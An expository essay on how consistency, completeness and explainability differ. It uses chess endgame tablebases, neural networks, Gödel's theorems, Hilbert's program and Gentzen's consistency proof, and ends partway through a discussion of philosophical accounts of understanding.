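# What it takes for a system to be understandable: explainability, completeness and consistency

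## Three different questions about a system

Consistency, completeness and explainability are properties of systems such as mathematical theories, databases and computer programs. A system is consistent if it never contradicts itself, complete if it settles every question in its domain, and explainable if some audience can come to understand it, given a suitable account of it. A chess database shows that a system can be free of contradictions and gaps without making sense to anyone.

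### The seven-piece tablebase

An endgame tablebase lists who wins from every arrangement of a few chess pieces if both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that a chess engine, the usual kind of chess program, finds strong moves in any position but mostly can't guarantee perfect play, while a tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the position, up to its limit on the number of pieces. Full tablebases now cover up to seven pieces, counting both kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished one, called Syzygy, in 2018. It holds 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

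Programs build such tables by working backwards from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis. The program generates every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces and marks those in which Black is checkmated. Next it marks every position from which White can mate in one move, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a position already marked, and so on. Each pass goes one half-move (a move by one player) further from mate. The program does the same for Black's wins. When a pass adds no new positions, every unmarked position is a draw. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, warns that the correct lines in such databases can look "artificial" and include counter-intuitive moves.

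That is an understatement for the longest wins. The record comes from an earlier set, the Lomonosov tablebases of 2012, because these count moves to checkmate, whereas Syzygy counts moves to the next capture or pawn move. In the record position White, with a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight, forces mate in 549 moves. Haworth (2013), in *Chess endgame news*, divides the win into phases. On move 6 White promotes the pawn to a knight. The same seven pieces then stay on the board for 503 moves, until White gives up the knight for the rook and mates within the remaining 40. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes tablebases, complains in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) that counting to mate favors positions with an artificial preamble, here the first six moves. Without the preamble and the closing phase, about 500 difficult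 moves remain.

Nobody seems able to say what White is doing in these wins. In *An ultimate Steel King*, the Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé (2006) called the play in a 330-move win from the same family "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful", and pointed out that White's knight stood on one square for 76 moves and later for another 54. Eight years later he compared the positions after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves in the 549-move win, and found that he could not put them in order. All five looked equally far from a win, and Black even seemed freer after 400 moves than after 200. This is one strong amateur reporting on himself, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with a panel of grandmasters would be. Engines fare badly too. When Haworth had the commercial program Fritz 10 defend the record position, it held out past the fifty moves that earn a draw under tournament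 rules, but lost a knight on move 53 and was mated on move 66, about 480 moves sooner than with best defence.

Three questions about the tablebase now come apart.

The table is consistent, meaning that it does not contradict itself. Each position has one entry, and the entries fit together. For example, a position listed as mate in three half-moves must offer a move into one listed as mate in two half-moves. A second program can check the whole table for this.

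A tablebase settles every question in its domain, once someone has said what the domain is. ChessOK's *Welcome to the online 7-man tablebases* advertises exact evaluations for all positions with up to seven pieces in the Lomonosov set. revoof calls Syzygy the first truly complete seven-piece tablebase, because the Lomonosov team skipped the endings with six pieces against a lone king. Both sets leave out positions in which a player may still castle. The domain must also specify the rules. In a tournament, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the 549-move win would not be a win. The Lomonosov evaluations are for chess without that rule.

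Can someone see why it gives its answers? They can for some positions. With king and queen against a lone king, any teacher can explain that White wins by confining the black king to the edge of the board, bringing up the white king, and giving mate. Nobody has offered a similar explanation for the record position.

A system can answer every question consistently and still be wrong. A file that listed "draw" for every position would give exactly one answer for each, and many of those answers would be false. The tablebase is correct because of how its makers computed it, not because it is complete and consistent.

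### Explainable to whom, and with what

Consistency and completeness depend only on the system, while explainability also depends on an audience and an account. A system is explainable to an audience if some account that the audience can follow lets them understand the system. If everyone forgot chess tomorrow, the tablebase would be as consistent and complete as it is today, but it would no longer be explainable to anyone.

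Software engineers have reached much the same view. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compared four earlier definitions of an explanation and found that each includes an audience, called a "target group" or an "addressee". Its running example is a smart coffee machine, whose owners, repairers and programmers all need different accounts of it. The definitions differ in how much they require, from making any representative member of the group understand the matter to only contributing to understanding. Leue and colleagues prefer the weaker requirement because a single piece of information is rarely enough for someone to understand. They also propose requiring explanations to be correct. They are right to, since a reassuring falsehood could count as an explanation if the definition considered only the effect on the audience.

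It also matters which aspect of the system is being explained. It is easy to explain how the tablebase got its entries, and the paragraph on retrograde analysis above mostly does so, but that explanation is little help in understanding why White wins the record position. The same problem can arise even when the winning method is a short list of rules. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes how to verify a written strategy for a chess endgame by tabulating the positions and working backwards to confirm that White always mates. The check is straightforward and establishes that the strategy works, but it doesn't explain the strategy's success because it gives no intuitive argument for why it works.

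"Explained" and "explainable" are also different. A system is explained once somebody has given the account and the audience has understood it. Chess players noticed that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, often pushed the pawn on the edge of the board far up towards the enemy king. According to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), masters settled on the explanation that the pawn takes squares away from the king. Nothing in AlphaZero changed when somebody first worked this out, so its habit was already explainable before it was explained.

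A lack of explanations so far is poor evidence that none is possible. The grandmaster John Nunn drew usable advice from databases for smaller endgames in three books in the 1990s, and he expected more to follow. To prove that the 549-move win is unexplainable, someone would have to show that any explanation would be too long or too unfamiliar for a human player to follow. No one has shown this, so for now the win is only unexplained.

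How much, then, does the "-able" allow? *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) takes a strict line. A system is explainable to a group only if some means, whether a human expert, another program or the system itself, is able to produce the explanation; its mere existence in theory is insufficient. That suits an engineer who has to deliver a product with explanations attached. For the question whether people could ever understand a given system, the looser reading is more useful, on which a suitable account need only exist. But even then it must be an account that the audience can follow, and what people can follow depends on what they have to work with:

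- **Time.** The tablebase is itself a true and exhaustive account of who wins where. A person reading one Syzygy entry per second would need about 13 million years to get through it.
- **Training.** "The rook cuts off the king" explains a win to a club player and means nothing to someone who learned the moves yesterday. The 2026 work on motifs leans on this: it compares two candidate moves and reports, in words, which features familiar to players (a restricted piece, say, or a pawn with no enemy pawn left to stop it) appear after one move and not after the other.
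- **Equipment.** A computer that lets a student try out variations is a fair aid. One that simply supplies the answers is not, or everyone with a copy of the tablebase would count as understanding it.

Every finite system is explainable given unlimited time and equipment, but hardly any are explainable in five minutes to someone with no training. A claim that a system is explainable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the time, equipment and training assumed. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* predicts that particular fields will settle on standards for what needs to be explained to whom. "Explainable" could then mean meeting the field's standard.

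### Complete system, complete explanation

Much of the confusion in this area arises because "complete" and "consistent" can describe either a system or an explanation of it, and writers switch between the two uses without noticing.

A tablebase is complete if it has an entry for every position in its domain, and an explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant to what it explains. Either can be complete without the other. The teacher's advice about king and queen against king is an incomplete explanation of part of a complete table, because it leaves out the stalemate traps. Conversely, a programmer could completely explain a small program that handles only four-piece endings and fails on everything else.

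"Consistent" can likewise describe either a system or an explanation of it. Suppose a hospital database gives two birth dates for one patient. The database is inconsistent, but there may be a consistent explanation, such as that two clerks copied the date from different forms and one form had a misprint. Someone can also explain a faultless system with statements that contradict each other. So a company that promises "complete and consistent explanations" of its software has not promised that the software itself is complete or consistent, and a proof that the software is both would not supply an explanation of it.

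### Formal theories and neural networks

Two kinds of system raise these questions most sharply: the formal theories of mathematical logic and the neural networks behind current AI.

A formal theory has a language, axioms and rules. The language determines which strings of symbols count as statements. The axioms are the statements taken as given, and the rules determine which new statements can be derived from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements in the list by a rule. The theory proves the last statement in the list.

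Here is a very small theory of addition. Write 0 for zero and S for "the number after", so that S0 is one and SS0 is two. There are two axioms, which hold for any numbers x and y:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

The theory uses the rules of ordinary logic. Two of them are enough for a first proof, that one plus one equals two. The first lets us replace a letter with any number, and the second lets us replace an expression with another that equals it.

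1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the second axiom, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the first axiom, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, by using line 2 to replace S0 + 0 in line 1.

A program can check these lines without any notion of what a number is.

The theory is consistent, because its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. But it is far from complete. It cannot prove 0 = S0, because that is false of the ordinary numbers. It also cannot prove that 0 and S0 differ, because both axioms would still hold if zero were the only number and came after itself. Even so, a schoolchild can understand the theory, whereas the tablebase is complete but hard to understand.

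A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. One that rates chess positions could take 768 numbers as input, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, with a 1 if that piece is on that square and a 0 if not. Its output could be a single number that estimates White's chances. Layers of small units connect the input to the output. In a common design, each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For example, if a unit has weights 0.5, −2 and 0.25 and a bias of −0.25, the inputs 1, 0 and 1 give a total of 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the unit passes on 0.5. If the middle input is 1 instead, the total is −1.5, so the unit passes on 0.

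The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and after training they stay the same whatever the input. The numbers the units pass along are its internal activations, which change with every input. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters. It starts with random values. It then runs the network on an example with a known answer, such as a tablebase entry, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter a little would reduce that error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this with more examples, often for millions of rounds. A program whose behavior comes from numbers adjusted in this way is a learned model.

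A learned model such as the chess network returns one number for every position, so it is complete and consistent in the barest sense, as is the file that lists "draw" everywhere. But its outputs can still contradict each other in ways that matter. For example, it might rate a position as a certain win for White and then rate every position White can move into as lost for White. Ordinary training doesn't rule out such contradictions, whereas retrograde analysis does so entry by entry.

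The network has much the same explainability problem as the tablebase. Anyone with the file can read every parameter and redo every multiplication, and the method that produced the parameters can be described in a paragraph, but none of this explains why the network rates one position above another. In one respect the network is harder to explain, because each entry in a tablebase has a plain meaning, such as "White mates in 31", while a weight of −2 in the middle of a network has no obvious meaning, and a large language model has billions of weights.

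## Consistency and completeness in formal theories

The small theory of addition in the previous section proves that one plus one is two, but it cannot prove that zero differs from one. Logicians describe what such a theory has and lacks with the terms consistency and completeness, which are defined using two relations between a theory T and a statement φ.

T ⊢ φ, read "T proves φ", means that the rules of logic lead from T's axioms to φ in finitely many steps. T ⊨ φ, read "φ follows from T", means that φ is true in every model of T. A model of T is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol of the language, in which all of T's axioms are true. The theory of addition has the ordinary numbers as one model and a single object that comes after itself as another. It neither proves nor refutes 0 = S0, because that sentence is false in the first model and true in the second. The logic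 here is first-order logic, in which "every" (∀) and "some" (∃) range over the objects in the model and not over sets of them. The sign ¬ means "not".

| Property | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| T is consistent | For no φ do both T ⊢ φ and T ⊢ ¬φ hold | T never proves a statement and its negation |
| The logic is sound | If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊨ φ | Whatever the rules derive really follows |
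| The logic is complete | If T ⊨ φ, then T ⊢ φ | The rules can derive everything that follows |
| T is complete | For every φ, T ⊢ φ or T ⊢ ¬φ | T settles every statement in its language |
| T is decidable | Some algorithm determines, for any φ, whether T ⊢ φ | A machine can always find out whether a statement is a theorem |
| T is effectively axiomatized | Some algorithm determines, for any φ, whether φ is an axiom of T | A machine can recognize the axioms, and so can check proofs |

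An inconsistent theory is useless because it proves every statement. Suppose T proves both φ and ¬φ, and let ψ be any statement. Since T proves φ, it also proves "φ or ψ", and from this and ¬φ it proves ψ. An inconsistent theory is therefore trivially complete, so completeness is only interesting for consistent theories.

A complete theory is decidable if it is effectively axiomatized. To find out whether T proves φ, a program generates every possible proof in order of length until it finds a proof of φ or of ¬φ, and one must exist because T is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives this argument but leaves out the condition on the axioms. Without that condition the claim is false, since the theory of all arithmetical truths is complete but undecidable. The converse is also false, since some incomplete theories are decidable.

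### Group theory and the completeness theorem

The axioms for a group describe a way of combining two things into a third. They require that (ab)c = a(bc), that some element e changes nothing (ea = ae = a), and that every a has an inverse b with ab = ba = e. They leave open whether ab = ba for all a and b. This holds for the integers, which form a group under addition. It fails for shuffles of three cards, which also form a group. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. Since both groups are models of the axioms and the logic is sound, group theory proves neither the statement that ab = ba for all a and b nor its negation.

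Mathematicians don't generally regard the incompleteness of the group axioms as a defect. They chose the axioms to fit numbers, shuffles and the symmetries of crystals, so that one proof would apply to all of them. An axiom that settled whether ab = ba would exclude some groups.

Every first-order statement that holds in all groups can be proved from the group axioms. This follows from the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation and published in 1930. The theorem concerns the logic, so it applies to every first-order theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007), he proved it by showing that any statement of first-order logic is either true in some model or refutable.

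A statement of the form ∀x∃y ψ(x, y), where ψ contains no further "every" or "some", requires that an object x₀ have a partner x₁ such that ψ(x₀, x₁), that x₁ have a partner x₂ such that ψ(x₁, x₂), and so on. After any number of steps, the list of conditions is finite. If at some step no assignment of truth values satisfies the list, a finite calculation shows this and can be converted into a proof that the original statement is false. Otherwise, every list is satisfied by at least one assignment, and by only finitely many. These assignments form a tree in which each one branches into those that extend it. An infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point must contain an infinite path, and that path describes a model in which the statement is true.

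The incompleteness theorems of 1931 are compatible with the completeness theorem because they concern particular theories. They show that a theory such as Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes some statement G. If G were true in every model of Peano arithmetic, the completeness theorem would guarantee a proof of it. So G must be false in some model, even though it is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

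We can obtain such an unintended model by adding a new symbol c to arithmetic, with the axioms c > 0, c > S0, c > SS0 and so on forever. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and the ordinary numbers satisfy any finite number of them if c stands for a large enough number. So the extended theory is consistent, and by the completeness theorem it has a model. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number.

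### Two theories that settle every question

The theory of dense linear orders without endpoints describes points on a line using one relation, < ("comes before"). Under its axioms, no point comes before itself, a < b and b < c imply a < c, one of any two different points comes before the other, another point lies between them, and there is no first or last point. The fractions in their usual order are a model of this theory.

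This theory is complete. Georg Cantor showed how to match the points of any two of its models, preserving their order, if each model's points can be listed one after another. The method alternates between the lists, taking the next unmatched point each time. That point lies either between two matched points or beyond all of them, and the other model has a point in the corresponding position because it has no gaps and no ends. Every point is eventually matched, so the two models are copies of each other and the same statements are true in both. If the theory could neither prove nor refute some statement φ, the completeness theorem would give one model where φ is true and another where it is false, and Gödel's construction ensures that the points of both can be listed. But the same statements must be true in both models, so no such φ exists.

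The theory is also decidable, by a method that removes "some" and "every" from a statement step by step. For instance, "some z lies after a, after b and before c" becomes "a < c and b < c". When no such words are left, the statement reduces to true or false. The theory is understandable as well as complete, because a picture of a line without gaps or ends explains nearly every answer.

Presburger arithmetic is complete as well, but much harder to use. It combines the two axioms for addition with axioms saying that zero is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. It also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and Sx has it whenever x does, then every number has it. It has no multiplication, but its language can still express that every number is even or odd, or that from some point on every number is a sum of threes and fives. Mojżesz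 Presburger proved in 1929 that the theory is complete and decidable. His method also removes "some" and "every", using extra notation for divisibility by 2, by 3 and so on.

Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* that there is a constant c > 0 such that every decision procedure for the theory, for all sufficiently large n, needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of length n. Increasing n by 1/c squares that number. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture about computation, so no future algorithm can beat the bound. This is the worst case, and many short statements are quick to decide. The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs.

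A student can follow the procedure and understand why it works in an afternoon, but running it on some statements of moderate length could take longer than the universe will last. Completeness guarantees that a proof or a refutation exists, even when finding it is infeasible.

### Peano arithmetic and the set of all truths

Peano arithmetic has zero, successor, addition and multiplication. Seven of its axioms form a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic, which covers the basic behavior of these operations. The rest are the instances of induction:

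[φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx))] → ∀x φ(x)

Peano arithmetic has one induction axiom for each formula φ(x). A formula, unlike a statement, may contain a variable that stands for no particular number, as "x is even" does. The list of axioms is infinite, but a program can recognize whether a string is an axiom. Much of ordinary number theory can be carried out in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it is incomplete, and no algorithm can decide which statements are provable in it.

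Multiplication alone does not make a theory incomplete. Thoralf Skolem found in 1930 that the theory of multiplication without addition is complete, and Alfred Tarski showed the same for the real numbers with both operations. Although Tarski's theory covers fractions and square roots, no formula in its language picks out exactly the whole numbers, so the incompleteness of Peano arithmetic does not carry over to it.

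One could avoid incompleteness by taking as axioms all the statements in the language of Peano arithmetic that are true of the ordinary numbers. This theory, called true arithmetic, is complete because for every φ either φ or ¬φ is true, and it is consistent because they are never both true. But it gives no general method for finding out which statements are true, because by Gödel's first theorem no algorithm can recognize, or even list, a set of axioms for it. Tarski's theorem on truth gives a stronger result, that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of true statements. No program could work out true arithmetic in the way that one completed the seven-piece tablebase, by computing every entry.

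### How the first incompleteness theorem works

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by proving that if a theory T is consistent, is effectively axiomatized and contains Robinson arithmetic, then there is a statement in T's language that T neither proves nor refutes. All three hypotheses are needed, because inconsistent theories are complete, true arithmetic is complete but cannot be effectively axiomatized, and Presburger arithmetic is complete but lacks multiplication. The third hypothesis can be weakened to require only that Robinson arithmetic can be translated into T's language so that T proves the translated axioms, so the theorem also covers set theory.

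Coding assigns a number to each symbol, say 1 for 0, 2 for S, 3 for +, 4 for × and 5 for =. The code of a string is the product of successive primes raised to the numbers of its symbols. The statement 0 = S0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 2 and 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5² × 7¹ = 85,050. Factorizing the code recovers the statement. A proof is a list of strings, so it has a code too. The notation ⌜φ⌝ means the code of φ.

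A program can check proofs in T, so there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds when x codes a proof in T of the statement coded by y. For each number n, T proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) if n codes a proof of φ, and ¬Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) if it does not. Let Prov(y) abbreviate ∃x Prf(x, y), which means that some number codes a proof of the statement coded by y. T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) whenever φ has a proof, but it need not prove ¬Prov(⌜φ⌝) when φ has none, because that would mean excluding infinitely many numbers at once.

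A formula with a variable x has a code, and one can substitute that code for x in the formula. If the formula's code is n, let sub(n) be the code of the result. Let B(x) be the formula ¬Prov(sub(x)), let b be its code, and let the Gödel sentence G be B(b). Then sub(b) is the code of B(b), which is G, so T proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

The construction of G shows that G and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about the common description of G as meaning "I am not provable".

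If T is consistent, it does not prove G. Suppose it did. Then T would prove Prov(⌜G⌝), because there is a proof, and also ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), because that is equivalent to G, so T would be inconsistent. G is therefore true if T is consistent, since no number codes a proof of it.

Gödel's argument that T cannot refute G assumes more than consistency. Suppose T proves ¬G, and so proves that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, there is no such number, and T proves separately for 0, 1, 2 and every other number that it does not code a proof of G. This is bizarre but not a contradiction. To rule it out, Gödel assumed that T is ω-consistent, meaning that T never proves "some number has property A" while also proving, for each number, that it lacks A. It would be enough to assume that T proves no false statement of the form "some number passes this check".

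Rosser replaced Gödel's sentence with one that requires only plain consistency. His sentence R is provably equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code". Suppose T is consistent. If T proves R, by a proof with code n, then no number below n codes a proof of ¬R, and T can verify this by checking finitely many numbers. T then proves that R has a proof with no smaller proof of ¬R, so T also proves ¬R. If instead T proves ¬R, by a proof with code n, then T can verify that no number up to n codes a proof of R. T then proves that any proof of R would have a code above n, and so would have a smaller proof of ¬R, which means T also proves R. Both cases contradict the consistency of T, so T proves neither R nor ¬R.

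Adding G or R as a new axiom does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory meets the same hypotheses and has its own unprovable sentence. Any theory that has G as an axiom proves G in one line, so the theorem does not show that some truths are unprovable in every theory.

### The second theorem, and a consistent theory that proves a falsehood

Let Con(T) be the statement ¬Prov(⌜0 = S0⌝), that no number codes a proof in T that zero equals one. The second theorem is that T does not prove Con(T), if T is consistent, effectively axiomatized and contains enough arithmetic. The usual proofs need somewhat more than Robinson arithmetic, roughly induction for formulas without "every" and "some". They also need the formula Prov to behave like provability in three respects:

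- If T proves φ, then T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝).
- T proves that if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs, so does ψ.
- T proves that if φ has a proof, so does Prov(⌜φ⌝).

Given these conditions, T can prove that if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, since the argument uses only arithmetic about codes. So T proves Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which is impossible if T is consistent. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first full proof in 1939, in some seventy pages.

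The conditions on Prov matter because without them a theory may be able to prove a version of its own consistency. Suppose φ counts as provable only if it has a proof with no smaller proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, this definition gives exactly the same theorems, yet T can prove that 0 = S0 is unprovable in this sense. T has a proof of 0 ≠ S0, with some code n, and can prove that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = S0, so any proof of 0 = S0 would be too large to count. T still cannot prove its consistency in the ordinary formulation.

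Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent theory can have a false theorem. An example is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is the new theory, because a contradiction derived from ¬Con(PA) would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the second theorem rules out. The new theory then proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = S0 in PA, even though it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not code such a proof.

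By the completeness theorem, the new theory has a model. The model contains an object that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = S0", but this object is larger than every ordinary number, and decoding it yields no finite list of statements. The theory also proves its own inconsistency, since an inconsistency in PA would carry over to any extension of PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA) either, and gives PA's consistency as a reason. The conclusion is right, but this example shows that consistency alone is not enough to establish it. The argument also needs the assumption that PA proves no false existence claims.

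If a consistent theory containing Robinson arithmetic proves "every number passes this check", where the check is a finite calculation, then the statement is true. If it were false, some number would fail, and the theory would also prove that it fails, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't apply to ¬Con(PA), because ¬Con(PA) asserts that some number fails such a check, and no finite search can refute that.

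### What Hilbert hoped for and what Gentzen proved

The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to protect mathematics from contradiction. Around 1900, paradoxes in set theory had shown that plausible reasoning about infinite collections could end in contradiction, and critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer wanted to give up parts of classical mathematics. In 1921 Hilbert proposed to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all" (quoted in Zach, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*). Mathematicians would formalize classical mathematics as axioms and rules, then prove the formal theory consistent by "finitary" means, which deal only with concrete signs that a person can take in completely. For example, 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 is finitary because writing 11 before 111 gives the same row of strokes as writing 111 before 11.

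The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes how the program's goal grew during the 1920s. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, objected that the program would secure consistency but not truth. Hilbert came to require also that whenever infinite methods prove a statement that one can check by calculation, the statement is true. Infinite methods would then be a shortcut that one could in principle do without.

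*Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) shows how Hilbert meant to prove arithmetic consistent. He replaced "every" and "some" with terms of the form εA, which stands for a number with property A if there is one. The main axiom for such a term is "if A holds of t, then A holds of εA". Suppose a derivation of 0 ≠ 0 uses a single term εA. If 0 replaces εA everywhere, the derivation contains only calculations, and every axiom in it can be checked. If all the axioms are true, the derivation leads from truths to a falsehood, which the rules do not allow. If an axiom is false, it must have the form "if A holds of t, then A holds of 0", where A is true of t, so some number has property A. Searching upward from 0 finds the smallest such number, and putting it in place of εA makes every axiom true. The derivation would then again lead from truths to a falsehood, so it cannot exist.

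When many terms are nested inside each other, correcting one can make another incorrect, so the proof has to show that the corrections eventually end. Wilhelm Ackermann, a student of Hilbert's, thought he had shown this. Hilbert announced in 1928 that the consistency of number theory was established, and Bernays still believed it in April 1931. John von Neumann then found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

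By that time Gödel's second theorem had made it unlikely that any repair would work. If there were a finitary proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic could reproduce all finitary reasoning, then it would prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel at first left open the possibility that some finitary methods lie outside the formal theories. Since about 1934 nearly everyone has accepted that the finitary methods in use before his theorems all fit inside Peano arithmetic. Michael Detlefsen has defended Hilbert by arguing that other formulas express consistency equally well. But the formulas that avoid Gödel's result rely on unusual notions of provability, such as one that counts a proof only if there is no smaller proof of the negation, and Hilbert would probably not have accepted them.

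Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using one principle that goes beyond it. A number game that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944 makes the principle easier to grasp. Suppose the game starts with 4, written as 2². Replacing every 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives 27 − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and replacing every 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next numbers are 60 and 83. Goodstein proved that the sequence eventually reaches zero from any starting number.

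The trick is to replace the base with a symbol ω that counts as larger than every number. Then 4, 26, 41 and 60 become:

- ω^ω
- ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2
- ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1
- ω²·2 + ω·2

Changing the base leaves the expression unchanged, and subtracting 1 lowers it. These expressions name ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. A step down from ω lands on some finite number n, after which at most n steps remain, and similar reasoning works up through ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinals that Goodstein's sequences need all lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

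Gentzen's consistency proof uses the same descent. In the version he published in 1938, he assigned ordinals below ε₀ to derivations and gave a mechanical procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a lower ordinal. Repeating the procedure would produce an endless descent, which is impossible, so no derivation of a contradiction exists. The proof is often summarized as "induction up to ε₀", which *Goodstein revisited* (2014) calls very coarse.

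The proof's only non-finitary assumption is that no mechanically generated sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018) adds that no smaller ordinal would suffice, in the sense that Peano arithmetic already proves the corresponding principle for each ordinal below ε₀. Zach sees the infinite returning here "through a back door", since Hilbert's method removes it from the derivations, but showing that the method always succeeds may require it again.

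*Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007) repeats a French mathematician's joke that Gentzen justified ordinary induction by means of a much longer induction, and traces the joke to unease about whether his proof is circular. The reply is that Peano arithmetic allows induction for formulas of any complexity, while Gentzen needed the longer induction only for properties that a calculation can check. More exactly, according to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018), the theory in which Gentzen's proof can be carried out is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic, since each proves things that the other does not.

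A few mathematicians have remained unconvinced that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, said in 2010 that he seriously suspected it might be inconsistent. A year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that it was, but withdrew it when Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error. Chow replies to the doubters that every consistency proof has to assume something, and that a theory's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who doubted the theory. Most mathematicians are satisfied by a much simpler argument, which is that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers and so cannot imply a contradiction. This argument assumes more about the infinite than Gentzen's does, but someone who finds the ordinary numbers clear can see at once why it works.

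## What it is to understand something

Whether a system is explainable depends on what counts as understanding it, and philosophers don't agree on a definition. Many start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts depend on one another, and that someone who has this grasp can show it by answering new questions. They disagree about whether the grasp or the ability to answer is more fundamental, and about whether "grasp" means anything more than "know".

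The word also covers several states, of which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates three. "I understand that the meeting is at two" usually just expresses knowledge. "I understand why the house burned down" concerns the explanation of a single fact. Someone can also understand a whole subject, such as politics or chess endgames, to varying degrees and despite a few mistaken beliefs. A player who looks up a position in the seven-piece tablebase knows that White wins. Understanding why White wins takes more, and understanding endgames takes more still.

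Someone may know why something happens without understanding why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows why the tides rise and fall, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the cause produces the effect. For instance, she can't yet say why there is also a high tide on the side of the earth away from the moon.

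### A box with ten switches

Suppose a sealed box has ten switches and a lamp. Inside, each raised switch sends one unit of current to a relay, which lights the lamp if it receives at least six units. The operator has never seen the inside, but she has a book that correctly lists whether the lamp lights for each of the 1,024 switch settings. She can predict everything the box will do, but if someone asks her why the lamp is on, she can only point to the entry for that setting. Does she understand the box?

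Most people would say no. The difficulty is to say what she lacks, and the main accounts of understanding give different answers.

### Dependence and ability

Carl Hempel held that we explain why a metal bar rusted by deducing it from a law and a description of the bar and the damp air. On this account, a person who understands the rusting grasps a connection between statements. Jaegwon Kim contrasted this with the view that we grasp connections in the world, and the box gives a reason to prefer that view. Someone who sees the lamp on, and knows how the box works, can deduce that at least six switches are up. The deduction is valid, but it doesn't explain why the switches are up, because the lamp depends on the switches and not the reverse.

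Stephen Grimm and John Greco, among others, hold that dependence relations are what we understand. Greco distinguishes the thing understood from the means of understanding it. When a visitor uses a good map to understand how Manhattan's streets are laid out, the streets are what she understands and the map is her means of understanding them. Grimm adds that to grasp a structure, a person must not only agree that it exists but also be able to anticipate how a change in one part would, or would not, change the others.

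By this standard the operator understands very little. She can learn from her book that the lamp depends on the switches, because two lines that differ only in switch 3 may show the lamp on in one and off in the other. But she has no idea what connects the switches to the lamp. The weak point of the account is the word "grasp". Someone could believe, on good authority, that the lamp depends on a relay and the relay on a current, yet be unable to use the information. To explain what this person is missing, Grimm appeals to an ability.

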